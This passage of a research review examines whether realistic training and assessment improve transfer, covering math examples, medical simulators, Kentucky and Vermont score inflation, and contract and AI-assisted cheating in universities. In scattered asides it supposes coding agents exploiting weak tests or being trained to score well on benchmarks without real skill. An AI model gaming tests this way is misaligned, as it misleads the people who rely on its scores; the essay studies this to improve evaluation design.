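According to the university's account, *Concrete examples don't help students learn math, study finds* (2008), students who saw two or three concrete examples still did no better than chance, even when the researchers explained how two of the examples were alike. When students had to compare two examples themselves, 44% did well and the rest still performed at chance level. Kaminski suggested that details about marbles or containers may divert attention from the mathematics. Someone who practises on a problem about two trains heading towards each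 other may learn only to solve train problems, and not recognise the same structure in a problem about rising water.

Critics questioned whether the comparison was fair. Jones (2009), in *Transfer, Abstraction, and Context*, pointed out that the cups and the shapes differed mathematically as well as in appearance, and that the researchers had prompted students to apply the old rules to a closely similar task. Outside a laboratory, people often have to notice for themselves that an old method applies. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2009), in *Concrete Instantiations of Mathematics*, cited the same conditions in defense of the comparison, since students who had learned from cups failed even with a prompt and no delay. Both points are reasonable, because failure on an easy transfer task is informative, but success on one is weak evidence that symbols prepare people for unfamiliar problems.

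De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, repeated the experiment with Belgian undergraduates and added a second test, about pizzas cut into thirds. The table shows the average percentage correct.

| Students learned from | Tested on the children's game | Tested on the pizzas |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 75 | 73 |
| Measuring cups | 50 | 84 |

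The original result held for the game, but on the pizza problem the students who had practiced with cups did better than those who had learned from shapes. Practice with cups prepared students well for the pizza problem, which also involves portions and remainders, but poorly for the game, whose objects do not stand for amounts. The students who had learned from shapes did about equally well on both. Concrete practice may therefore be better when a teacher knows that later problems will resemble it, while abstract practice is safer when they could be of any kind.

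Even the disadvantage on the game may have come from the choice of cups. In the original materials, a full cup played the role of zero, so combining two full cups left a full cup. Trninic and colleagues replaced it with an empty cup, which naturally adds nothing. They also told both groups that they were learning a children's game, instead of telling one group a story about a detergent company and the other a story about archaeology. With 38 Swiss students in each group, those who learned from cups scored 95% in the learning phase, against 70% for those who learned from shapes. On the original transfer game, the cup group scored 73% and the shape group 78%, a difference that could easily be chance. On a system with five elements written as ordinary numbers, the cup group scored 78% and the shape group 70%, which was also not a statistically significant difference.

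Trninic and colleagues made both changes at once, so they could only conjecture that the empty cup mattered more. The revision was minor, yet it nearly closed a gap of about 30 points. The new cups were no more realistic than the old ones, but students' everyday knowledge of cups now agreed with the rule they had to learn.

### Moving from cups to symbols

Teachers can combine concrete and abstract examples. In *"Concreteness fading" promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, McNeil and Fyfe (2012) taught one group first with measuring cups, then with the Roman numerals I, II and III, and finally with arbitrary symbols. A second group saw only symbols, and a third saw three concrete examples. The 73 students in the analysis took transfer tests immediately, after one week and after three weeks.

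Students who moved from cups to symbols averaged 22.9 out of 24 across the three tests, compared with 20.0 for the other two groups combined, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The symbols-only group outscored the concrete group 21.0 to 16.7 on the immediate test. After three weeks, the scores were 21.0 and 19.8, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The students attended a highly selective university and many had perfect scores, so the test may have missed some differences among the strongest students.

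The combined method may have succeeded because it moved gradually to symbols or simply because it showed the rules in such different forms. The concrete group also saw three examples, but all of them involved remainders. *The transfer of scientific principles using concrete and idealized simulations* offers some evidence for both explanations. It found that students transferred a principle better when the on-screen elements changed appearance midway, in either direction, and did best when the elements went from concrete to idealized.

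### Simulators that look like patients

Medical schools have tested the value of realism more often than mathematics teachers have, partly because a lifelike patient simulator can cost nearly $100,000. Most studies of these simulators compare students who train on one with students who receive no training, so they naturally find a benefit. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviews 24 studies that compared expensive, realistic simulators with simple ones. The skills included listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques and managing a cardiac arrest. Both kinds of simulator improved performance, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the realistic kind, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%.

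Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that trainees who used virtual reality scored 0.89 standard deviations higher on surgical skills than those who had conventional teaching. Trainees who used simple box trainers scored 0.71 higher, and the difference between the two kinds of simulator was not statistically significant. Life-support training is a partial exception. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* (2026) reports that realistic simulators immediately improve knowledge and skill there, but that it remains uncertain whether the gains last or carry over to the care of real patients.

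Realism can also have drawbacks. In *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence*, Massoth, Röder and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 135 medical students to life-support training on a more or a less realistic simulator. The more realistic simulator was no better and left students overconfident. *Simulation-based education in urology* warns that unnecessary detail can distract and overload beginners, which is much like Kaminski's explanation for the measuring cups.

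Two kinds of fidelity help explain these results. Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks and feels like the real thing, and functional fidelity is how closely it responds as a real patient or piece of equipment would. Raw chicken breast has almost no physical fidelity to a human arm, yet *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* describes teachers using it for practice in guiding a needle into a blood vessel by ultrasound. They use it because it has the physical properties that matter for the task. A plastic arm with convincing skin would be worse for practice if the ultrasound image did not change when the needle moved.

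Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, proposed dropping the word "fidelity" from medical education because people tend to take it to mean physical resemblance. They wanted designers to focus on whether the simulator makes the same demands on the trainee as the real situation. The best match then depends on the skill and the learner. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* suggests banana skin for novices learning to stitch, animal tissue for advanced trainees, and actors for practising difficult conversations.

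### Which features carry over

This functional match is the best-supported feature. It explains the small difference between costly and simple simulators, and it is consistent with the measuring cups working much better once their behavior matched the mathematics. A lifelike setting helps if it makes learners do the thinking that later problems require. Jasper's pupils, for example, had to find missing information, which is common in real work but rare in textbooks. If the setting is only decorative, learners may ignore it or, worse, rely on it.

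Variety probably matters too, since it makes misleading cues less reliable. The evidence is less clear than for functional match. Three concrete examples did not help Kaminski's students, but all three were about leftovers, and varied examples have to differ in the feature that might mislead. Researchers who train game-playing agents on varied levels also have to vary the features that might mislead the agents.

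The effect of feedback is harder to isolate, but several successful programmes included it. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* notes that cheap simulators can equal or surpass expensive ones when they match the task and a careful debriefing follows. In the modelling class, discussion made pupils defend the assumptions behind an answer. Both debriefing and discussion give learners information that a single mark for the final result would leave out.

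These features mainly protect against misleading cues. None of the studies gave learners a flawed grader, so they cannot show whether realistic practice would stop learners from exploiting one. They do suggest a priority for designers of training environments. Just as a chicken breast can be better practice than a realistic plastic arm, a plain program whose tests reliably fail when a repair is wrong may be better practice for a coding agent than a realistic company codebase with weak tests.

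## Kentucky and Vermont: performance tasks with consequences attached

In the 1990s, Kentucky and Vermont built statewide school assessments around portfolios and performance tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. A portfolio is a selection of a pupil's work from the whole year. In a performance task, the pupil makes or does something that a person then judges. Kentucky also paid teachers when scores rose and penalised schools that fell behind, so its schools had a reason to exploit any flaw in the scoring.

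Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In schools the usual symptom is score inflation, in which scores rise much more than learning does. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1999) explains that policymakers had seen this happen with multiple-choice tests and turned to performance assessments partly to avoid it. The argument was that teaching to a test made up of good tasks is good teaching.

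### How Kentucky scored its schools

The Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) was part of a 1990 reform that followed a court ruling against the state's school system. According to Stecher's *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform*, pupils answered open questions, wrote essays on demand and took part in "performance events", which included some group work. They also kept portfolios in writing and, for some years, mathematics. The writing portfolio had six pieces, including a personal narrative, a persuasive or informative piece and a letter about the pupil's growth as a writer. Classroom teachers scored the portfolios, although they could gain or lose from their school's results.

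Scorers placed work at one of four levels: Novice (0 points), Apprentice (40), Proficient (100) or Distinguished (140). A school where half the pupils are Novices, 40% are Apprentices and 10% are Proficient averages 26 points, close to the 26.4 that Education Week (1994) gives as the statewide fourth-grade average for 1993. If a fifth of all its pupils then move from Novice to Apprentice, the average rises to 34, although the share who are Proficient hasn't changed.

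The state wanted every school to reach 100 within about twenty years and set each school a new target every two years. *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, a highly critical account by Cunningham, reports that teachers in schools that did well enough received bonuses of up to $2,500. A school that did badly could be declared "In Crisis". Its staff went on probation under an outside educator who could have them dismissed, and parents received a letter offering them a transfer. The state put only nine schools in this category and dismissed no teachers on an outside educator's recommendation. Cunningham adds that most of the nine had merely done very well in the previous two years, which had raised their next target out of reach.

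### Rising scores and outside tests

Between 1992 and 1998 the average KIRIS index rose from 33.4 to 48.8 in elementary schools and from 40.0 to 51.3 in high schools. To find out how much of this rise was learning, researchers compared it with results on tests that carried no rewards or sanctions for Kentucky schools. These included the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state, and the ACT, a college admissions test. The table uses Cunningham's figures, except for the check on the NAEP reading gain.

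| Test | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| KIRIS, elementary reading | Pupils at Proficient or above rose from 11% in 1994 to 33% in 1998 | Almost all of the rise came in one year, 1994–95 |
| NAEP, fourth-grade reading | Rose between 1994 and 1998 | The share of pupils left out rose from 4% to 10%; a later check upheld the gain |
| NAEP, most other results | Rose slightly from 1992, but less than in other states | NAEP does not follow Kentucky's curriculum |
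| ACT | Flat through the 1990s, while the national average rose slightly | Designed for students applying to college |

The share of pupils who reached the standard for Proficient in reading on KIRIS rose from 11% in 1994 to 33% in 1998. If scores follow a bell curve and the standard stayed the same, that is a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average pupil of 1998 ahead of nearly four-fifths of the pupils of 1994. A gain this large, most of it within one year, is unlikely to come from learning alone.

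In a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Koretz and Barron examined how far the KIRIS gains represented real improvement. Koretz later wrote in Education Week (2008) that KIRIS had produced some of the most serious examples of score inflation in the research literature. Gaps between state tests and NAEP are often small. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite two studies, one covering 26 states and the other four, in which state scores outpaced NAEP by an average of 0.08 standard deviations.

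The comparison with outside tests has its own weaknesses. Cunningham attributes the NAEP reading gain to the growing number of excluded pupils, but Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher checked this using the excluded pupils' state test results and found the gain as large as before, so some of the reading improvement was probably real. Scores on a test that follows the state curriculum also ought to rise faster than scores on one that does not, an objection that Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* raised about a similar comparison in Texas. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, agree that gains need not carry over completely to be meaningful, and consider a simple comparison useful only when the gap is very large. *Source of Lake Wobegon* goes further, arguing that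 there is little evidence that high stakes inflate scores at all.

### How teachers raised the scores

Teachers' accounts also suggest that Kentucky's early gains were inflated. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the first gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills, although they had also changed their teaching broadly. Teachers had little reason to play down their own success, so this is fairly strong evidence, but it covers only the early years.

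Cunningham reports that much of the improvement came from persuading pupils to write something instead of leaving answers blank. Graders had only seconds for each answer, and a full page could earn an Apprentice rating even if it was not very good. Filling the page is a shortcut, since the pupil gains 40 points without learning the subject.

Teachers also rearranged lessons to suit the testing calendar. After a few years, Kentucky divided the elementary tests between two grades to lighten the burden. Many fourth-grade teachers then spent more time on the subjects tested in their grade (reading, writing and science), and fifth-grade teachers did the same with theirs (mathematics and social studies). A school could raise its score this way without pupils learning any more over the two years.

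Koretz's explanation is that teachers can coach pupils narrowly only if they can predict something about the test's content, format or scoring, and they usually can. Realistic tasks don't remove this problem. Writing a persuasive letter is worthwhile, but a teacher who knows that the state asks for one every year can drill pupils in a formula for it.

One way to detect such coaching is to mix some questions from earlier years with new ones of equal difficulty. If pupils do better on the repeated questions, the difference probably comes from preparing for those specific questions. This avoids the objection about NAEP, because both sets belong to the same test and cover the same curriculum. Developers of coding agents can similarly compare performance on bugs used in training with performance on comparable new ones.

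By 1998 the legislature had replaced KIRIS with a system that relied less on performance tasks. A review that year had endorsed parts of the programme, but Education Week (1998) quotes the reviewers as "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the programme. The new system gave partial credit within the two lowest performance levels, and the average elementary index rose from 48.8 to 60 in a year, which Cunningham attributes entirely to the new scoring.

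### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont had milder consequences than Kentucky but a more basic difficulty in getting two people to give the same portfolio the same score. The state began a pilot in 1990–91 with fourth and eighth graders. In mathematics, each pupil chose five to seven "best pieces" from the year's work, and teachers scored them on seven aspects of problem solving and communication. In writing, pupils submitted a best piece and several others. The state hoped to publish scores for comparing schools.

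The scores from the first full year were too inconsistent for that. Koretz considered them essentially meaningless (Rothman, 1992), and the RAND researchers urged Vermont to publish only statewide results. The next table shows Stecher's figures for the correlation between two raters' total scores. A correlation of 1 means a higher score from one rater always goes with a higher score from the other, while at 0.5 one rater's scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the other's.

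| Portfolio | 1991–92 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Better training and clearer scoring guides made total scores in mathematics acceptably reliable, but scores for the separate aspects never became reliable enough, and neither did writing scores. *The reliability of Vermont portfolio scores in the 1992-93 school year* (1994) suggests more conventional types of task and simpler scoring guides for writing. These changes would have meant giving up some of what made portfolios attractive. When every pupil submits different work, the scoring guide has to be general enough to cover all of it, which leaves more to the rater's judgment.

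Raters can also agree without measuring the right thing. Vermont gave all pupils a common test as well, and in 1993 researchers compared it with the mathematics portfolios. The portfolio scores correlated with the mathematics test at 0.35 in fourth grade and 0.31 in eighth. Their correlations with the writing test were about as high, between 0.33 and 0.38, even after the researchers corrected for disagreement between raters. The mathematics portfolios may therefore have partly measured how well pupils explain themselves. In Messick's terms, that would be construct-irrelevant variance, unless explaining was part of the mathematics the state wanted to assess.

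A portfolio score may also partly measure how much help pupils had. Only 65% of fourth-grade teachers and 44% of eighth-grade teachers limited the assistance they gave. A quarter of teachers said their pupils did not revise pieces at all, while 10% said the average piece went through three revisions. Help and revision are normal in a classroom, and revising with a teacher's advice is closer to how people write at work than a timed essay is. But two pupils with equal skill could end up with very different portfolios. The problem is worse with university assignments, since students can pay someone else to do the work.

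Researchers found that Vermont's teachers also adapted to the scoring guide, concentrating on the aspects of mathematics that earned points at the expense of the wider subject. The researchers changed educators' old saying "what you test is what you get" to "what you score is what you get", and called the practice "rubric-driven instruction".

### Why a few realistic tasks give an unreliable score

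Pupils who do well on one realistic task often do badly on the next, a problem that even perfect raters would not have solved. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) examined hands-on science and mathematics tasks for primary pupils. The tasks included testing which of three paper towels absorbed the most water, using batteries, bulbs and wires to find out what was inside six "mystery boxes", and investigating what conditions sow bugs prefer.

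Trained raters agreed so well on these tasks that one rater would have been enough, probably because all pupils did the same tasks and the scoring guides could be specific. But some pupils did well with the paper towels and poorly with the bugs, while others did the reverse. Differences in which tasks suited which pupils accounted for 82% of the variation in scores in one science study, 49% in a mathematics study and 48% in a statewide California science assessment. Performance varied considerably even from one mystery box to another.

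A short calculation shows why this calls for many tasks. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between pupils. In the California assessment, a single task had a reliability of 0.32. Suppose, then, that lasting differences contribute 32 units of variance and everything specific to the task contributes 68. Averaging over n tasks leaves the 32 units alone and divides the 68 by n:

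reliability = 32 / (32 + 68/n)

With five tasks, the unwanted part falls to 13.6 and reliability rises to 32/45.6, or 0.70. With eight tasks, reliability is 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Shavelson and colleagues used as their target. Each additional task then adds less, and reaching 0.90 takes about 20 tasks. The same calculation for all three studies gives the following values.

| Number of tasks | Science study | Mathematics study | California assessment |
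|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The California tasks took about 15 minutes each, and Shavelson and colleagues estimated that a dependable score would need 2.5 hours of testing. Longer tasks require even more testing time. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, found that pupils might need 9 to 17 tasks lasting one to three hours each for a dependable score. By comparison, a multiple-choice test can include 40 questions in a single sitting.

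Greater authenticity does not remove the problem. Shavelson and colleagues also analysed scores for Marine Corps riflemen on parts of their actual job, such as setting up a helicopter landing zone and performing CPR. One task had a reliability of 0.12, and reaching 0.80 would have taken about 35 tasks. Some of the variation may also come from the day of testing. When 26 pupils repeated the paper towel and bug tasks five months later, many who had done better on one task now did better on the other. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up, acknowledges that the effects of task and day are hard to separate when each task is given only once.

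Averaging over many pupils helps when ranking schools, and Shavelson and colleagues estimated that about 100 pupils doing five tasks each would be enough. But Kentucky rewarded schools for improvement. The difference between two uncertain averages is less reliable than either average, so some bonuses must have gone to schools that were merely lucky.

Having few tasks also makes coaching easier, since there is less to predict. Drawing many tasks from a broad range would fix both problems, but this is expensive when each task takes an hour and needs a human judge. Anyone who compares AI agents on a handful of long, realistic projects faces the same tradeoff.

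### Is coaching towards a good task worth having?

Defenders of these programmes could point to real changes in classrooms. About three-quarters of Vermont's mathematics teachers said their pupils spent more time applying knowledge to new situations, and 70% said pupils spent more time writing reports about mathematics. Kentucky's teachers spent more lessons on writing for different purposes and fewer on spelling and punctuation. Principals and teachers in Vermont complained about the workload but generally thought it worthwhile, and many principals planned to extend portfolios to grades where the state did not require them. In *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, the testing reform group FairTest rated the state's programme among the best in the country.

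On this view, coaching is less of a worry than with multiple-choice tests, because a pupil coached to write a persuasive letter can at least write one, while practice at eliminating wrong options is useless outside the test. Shavelson and colleagues offer some support for testing the real activity. Pupils' scores for short written answers about the science tasks were only weakly to moderately related to what observers saw them do, so a cheaper test might have measured something else.

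But the argument holds only if the coached skill carries over to other work, and the outside tests, NAEP and the ACT, are the best available evidence on that. They show some improvement in fourth-grade reading and little elsewhere, much less than KIRIS scores implied. These tests may have missed part of what pupils learned, such as how to plan and revise a long piece. However, in NAEP's own trial of writing portfolios, pupils' portfolio scores correlated at only 0.15 with their scores on NAEP's ordinary writing task, so the portfolios barely predicted how well the same pupils wrote on demand.

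Defenders of performance tests are probably right that they led to better lessons than multiple-choice tests would have, but the rewards in Kentucky still inflated the scores. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses the argument that evidence gathered when little depends on a test cannot justify using it for accountability, because people behave differently once the stakes rise. Similarly, a realistic task that accurately measures an AI agent's skill before training may stop doing so once the agent has been trained to score well on it.

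*Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) recommends redesigning tests to make score inflation harder, setting attainable targets, using several measures and giving professional judgment a role again. None of these requires more realistic tasks.

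## University coursework: cheating on authentic assignments

Kentucky's teachers could inflate scores by coaching pupils, but a university student who takes an assignment home can get someone else to do it. Clarke and Lancaster named this "contract cheating" in 2006. Some definitions cover only paid work, usually bought from a company known as an essay mill. A large Australian research project, which produced much of the evidence on the subject, also counted unpaid work by friends and relatives. Contract cheating exploits a scoring flaw, because lecturers mark the essay or report they receive and often cannot tell who wrote it.

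The project surveyed 14,086 students at eight universities. About 6% admitted to at least one kind of cheating, most often in exams. Students probably under-report buying work. Harper, in *Academic Integrity in Higher Education*, cites a 2021 estimate that 7.9% buy assignments from commercial services and submit them, based on a survey that gave students an incentive to answer truthfully.

Australian universities took a particular interest in the problem after a 2015 scandal, in which up to 1,000 students from 16 universities had hired a company called MyMaster to write their assignments and sit online tests. According to The Conversation, much of the response focused on making assignments harder for outsiders to complete, and many universities adopted authentic assessment for this purpose. Teaching guidance from the Australian National University presents authentic assessment as a way to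 reduce academic dishonesty. Western Sydney University's *Reduce contract cheating through smart assessment design* (2020) lists real-world tasks among those that students report being least likely to cheat on.

### What students order from essay-writing sites

In *Does authentic assessment assure academic integrity?*, published online in 2019, Ellis, van Haeringen and colleagues compared this belief with records of cheating. They collected 221 orders that students had placed on essay-writing websites and 198 assignments in which university staff had detected contract cheating. They rated each assignment from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five features of authenticity it had. The definitions below come from Contract Cheating and Assessment Design's *Additional Findings from a Survey of Students and Staff at Australian Universities*.

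| Feature | Definition | How a trainee teacher's lesson plan might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The task is common or fundamental in the profession | Teachers plan lessons every week |
| Fidelity | The task reflects how the profession does things | The plan follows a real school's format |
| Complexity | The task reflects the messiness of real problems | The class includes pupils with very different needs |
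| Impact | The result is shared or delivered in the real world | A school uses the plan |
| Feed forward | The task directly informs future practice | The trainee improves the plan for a later placement |

Students routinely outsourced assignments with none, some or all of these features. The few orders in Education were all for assignments that scored 4 or 5. All five features describe the task, not who does it, so a friend with teaching experience could write the lesson plan in the table and it would be just as authentic.

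The study cannot show whether students cheat less on authentic assignments, because it doesn't include the number of assignments of each kind that universities set. Suppose 60 out of 200 orders were for highly authentic work. If lecturers had set 1,000 highly authentic assignments and 1,000 others, students would have bought 6% of the authentic ones and 14% of the rest. If lecturers had set 300 highly authentic assignments and 1,700 others, the figures would be 20% and 8%. The same orders could mean that students cheat less than half as often on authentic assignments as on others, or more than twice as often.

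The researchers presented the project's results in ANZAM's *Contract Cheating A Circle of Paid and Unpaid Friends* (2019), where they acknowledged that settling this would require some kind of control group. Elsewhere in the presentation, they overstated their findings by writing that their data "debunked" the idea that authenticity discourages cheating by making students more engaged.

Another weakness of the detected cases is that they depend on which lecturers look for cheating and report it. In the project's staff survey, 44% did not refer suspected cases to the person responsible, most often because they thought cheating was impossible to prove. More than 70% of the online orders and detected paid cases came from two broad fields, Management and Commerce and Society and Culture. These are large fields, so the concentration does not necessarily mean that their students cheat more. The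 study does establish that authentic assignments are not immune to contract cheating.

### Which assignments students think others would outsource

The project also asked students how likely contract cheating was on 13 types of assignment. Their answers show which assignments seem easy to outsource, not how often students outsource them. *Educators need more resources to tackle contract cheating in universities* reports that about a third thought cheating was likely when an assignment had a short deadline or counted heavily towards the final mark. The figure was 19% for tasks that required research and analysis, 15% for tasks with no right answer, and 10% for tasks that developed professional skills.

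Times Higher Education's *Lecturers struggling to combat essay mills with assessment design* (2019) is less reassuring about realistic tasks. It reports that about a quarter of students who had not used essay mills, and a third of those who had, thought cheating probable on a range of common assignments that included "real world" tasks. The two accounts leave it unclear how safe from cheating students thought realistic assignments were.

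They agree, however, on the four types that seemed safest:

- tasks completed in class
- personalised and unique assignments
- vivas, in which students explain their written work aloud
- reflections on a practical placement

Even for these four, about 10% of students who had not cheated thought cheating was likely, as did 15–20% of students who had cheated. Only a quarter to a third of lecturers set them at least moderately often, probably because they take more staff time. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA (2022), recommends all four.

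### Realism, supervision and authorship

Most of these assignments are safer for reasons other than realism. A task done in class is safer because a lecturer is in the room, and a viva is safer because the student has to answer questions about the work. Either can be realistic or not, as the next table shows.

| Assignment | Realistic? | Supervised? | Evidence of who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
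| Essay written at home | Slightly | No | Very little |
| Report for a company, written at home | Yes | No | Very little |
| The same report, followed by a viva | Yes | Only during the viva | The student has to explain the report |
| Written exam in a hall | Slightly | Yes | Staff can check identity and watch the student work |
| The same exam taken at home | Slightly | No | Very little |

The two exams differ only in supervision. *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations* (Newton and Draper, 2025) associates the home version with high levels of cheating, which rose further during the COVID lockdowns. But students in the Australian survey reported more undetected cheating in supervised exams than in any other kind of assessment.

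Studies that change several features of an assignment at once can make authenticity look more protective than it is. Advocates of authentic assignments often cite a 2020 study by Sotiriadou and colleagues, in which students thought a small set of assignments would be harder to cheat on. But most of these were interactive oral assessments, and the study did not measure cheating. The students may have been responding to the conversation with an examiner rather than the realistic setting.

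A viva does not strictly prove authorship, since a student could study a bought report well enough to defend it, though that student would at least have learned something about the subject. The workload is a greater problem, and the University of Leeds' *Focus on pedagogic research* questions whether lecturers could hold mock interviews with 100 or 200 students. Checking how a coding agent made its repair also takes a lot of work, but it would be useful in either a realistic or a bare environment.

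### Generative AI and authentic assignments

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, students could have an assignment written without asking a friend or paying someone. Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, tested whether markers could recognise AI-written work and whether authentic assignments made this easier. They took six assignments from two British business schools, one from each undergraduate year at each school. Some were realistic case studies and others were literature reviews.

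For each assignment, the researchers prepared seven pieces of work. Past students wrote three, which had received a failing, a middling and a first-class mark. ChatGPT 3.5 rewrote sections of those three to make three more, and it wrote the seventh entirely, within 90 minutes. Two pairs of lecturers at each school marked the 21 pieces from their own school and then guessed which ones involved AI.

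The four pairs were right about 86%, 33%, 43% and 33% of the pieces. (The published list of guesses shows ten correct answers out of 21 for the third pair, which would be 48%.) A pair that answered "AI" every time would have scored 57%. However, Kofinas and colleagues counted "unsure" as a miss, which makes some lecturers look less accurate than they were. The second pair, for example, identified all seven first-year pieces correctly and were unsure about the other 14.

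The following table counts the correct guesses for each assignment, with both pairs combined.

| Assignment | Authenticity | Correct guesses out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| School 1, first year | High | 14 |
| School 1, second year | Medium | 5 |
| School 1, third year | Medium | 6 |
| School 2, first year | Low | 9 |
| School 2, second year | High | 1 |
| School 2, third year | Low | 7 |

Overall, markers were right 54% of the time on the highly authentic assignments and 57% on the least authentic ones, so there is no sign here that authenticity helps detection. But the two highly authentic assignments had the best and the worst results, so other differences between assignments and markers clearly mattered more. One lecturer in the most accurate pair of markers ran two of the modules and knew the assignments well. With only six assignments, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.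 None of the six took place in a real workplace, and the researchers excluded presentations and exams.

All six pieces written entirely by ChatGPT received marks between 55 and 70, above the pass mark of 40. Suspicion may also have hurt honest students. Three of the four pairs of markers gave lower marks to student work that had originally earned a first, and Kofinas and colleagues suspect that the markers penalised some of it for seeming too perfect.

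These lecturers knew that some of the work involved AI, which most likely made them more alert than usual. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) instead secretly submitted work written entirely by AI in five modules of a British psychology degree. Markers failed to detect 94% of it, and its grades averaged half a grade boundary above those of real students. The study did not compare more and less authentic assignments, but it gives a better idea of how often markers detect AI work in ordinary conditions. Similarly, according to TEQSA (2022), markers who were not looking for contract cheating by human ghostwriters did not detect it, while those asked to look found about 60%.

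Cheating succeeded less often in a smaller test. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Academic Integrity*, Duane (2026) asked business students to complete past assignments using any AI tool, with the aim of passing and avoiding detection by software. The assignments included spreadsheet analyses, industry reports and reflective diaries. Of the 21 pieces that lecturers graded, five (24%) passed and avoided detection. The students had two hours for work that normally took weeks, and they did not need to know the subject. Duane ran the test in 2023, so the result is weak evidence of what students can do with the tools of 2026. Kofinas and colleagues expected many of the signs that their best markers had used, such as disjointed passages, to disappear as the technology improved.

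A personal topic does not prevent students from using AI either. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* describes a first-year course in which detection software flagged about a fifth of the class despite several written warnings. The software makes mistakes, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Would students rather do meaningful work themselves?

Advocates of authentic assessment also argue, independently of detection, that students who see the point of an assignment will want to do it themselves. Some comments in the Australian survey support this. An engineering student wrote that even the worst student would love to try hard at design work, but that "useless" weekly quizzes were very unwelcome. Other students said that unfair, recycled or inauthentic assessment encouraged them to cheat.

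But a realistic purpose can also give students an excuse for cheating. Another engineering student justified working with others on assignments because "thats how the real world works". Fawns, Bearman and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Authentic assessment* that people in professional life often value the finished product more than the process and take shortcuts to get there. An assignment that copies those conditions faithfully gives students little reason to avoid shortcuts.

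Fawns and colleagues know of no evidence that authenticity in itself reduces cheating. They traced one confident claim in a 2024 handbook, that many studies show assessment design reduces misconduct, to a literature review. That review relied on an internal university presentation, a conceptual book chapter from 2008 and a case study that did not mention authenticity. The advocates may still be right, since few researchers have measured rates of cheating on comparable assignments. In *Authentic assessment is not an educational panacea*, a separate article for a general audience, Fawns (2024) adds that whether AI struggles with a real-world task depends on the particular task and context.

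The Australian survey offers the advocates some indirect support. Cheating was associated with dissatisfaction with teaching, a belief that there were lots of opportunities to cheat, and speaking a language other than English at home. A more meaningful assignment might reduce dissatisfaction, but so might clearer instructions or more help with English. The survey was also correlational, so cheating may have made students more inclined to criticise the teaching afterwards. An argument about students' motives applies to AI agents only if training gives the agents comparable motives.

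### Putting validity before cheating

Fawns and colleagues distinguish between academic integrity, which means encouraging students to work honestly, and assessment security, which means arranging conditions so that they have to. Security often conflicts with realism. For example, a supervised exam may forbid students to consult colleagues or use AI, although students will do both at work.

Phillip Dawson, one of Fawns's co-authors, and other assessment researchers propose to settle such conflicts by considering validity first. They see cheating as a problem mainly because a mark no longer shows what the student can do. An exam that a disabled student cannot take properly can cause the same problem. A measure that prevents some cheating may therefore do more harm than good if it makes honest students' marks less accurate. On this view, a realistic assignment done at home might be worth keeping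 despite the risk of cheating if it covers important abilities that a secure multiple-choice test would miss.

Dawson and colleagues also argue against AI rules that students are likely to break and staff cannot enforce, because markers then judge the work on the false assumption that students followed them. A lecturer who wants to know whether students can analyse a company's accounts without AI would have to watch them do it. If using AI well is part of the skill, the lecturer could allow it and assess how students check and correct its output.

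Universities that put validity first still need to find out who did the work. A report written by someone else is not evidence of the student's ability, however closely it resembles professional work. But universities can concentrate expensive checks on assignments that need to certify a particular ability, and leave the others open for practice and collaboration.

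## Game agents that learn the wrong cue, and the effect of varied levels

Game agents can go wrong even when the scoring is correct, unlike contract cheating, which exploits a scoring flaw. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that researchers at OpenAI built in 2018. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin at the right-hand end. The only reward is for collecting the coin, and touching an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels, a technique called procedural generation, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another.

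### How many levels agents need

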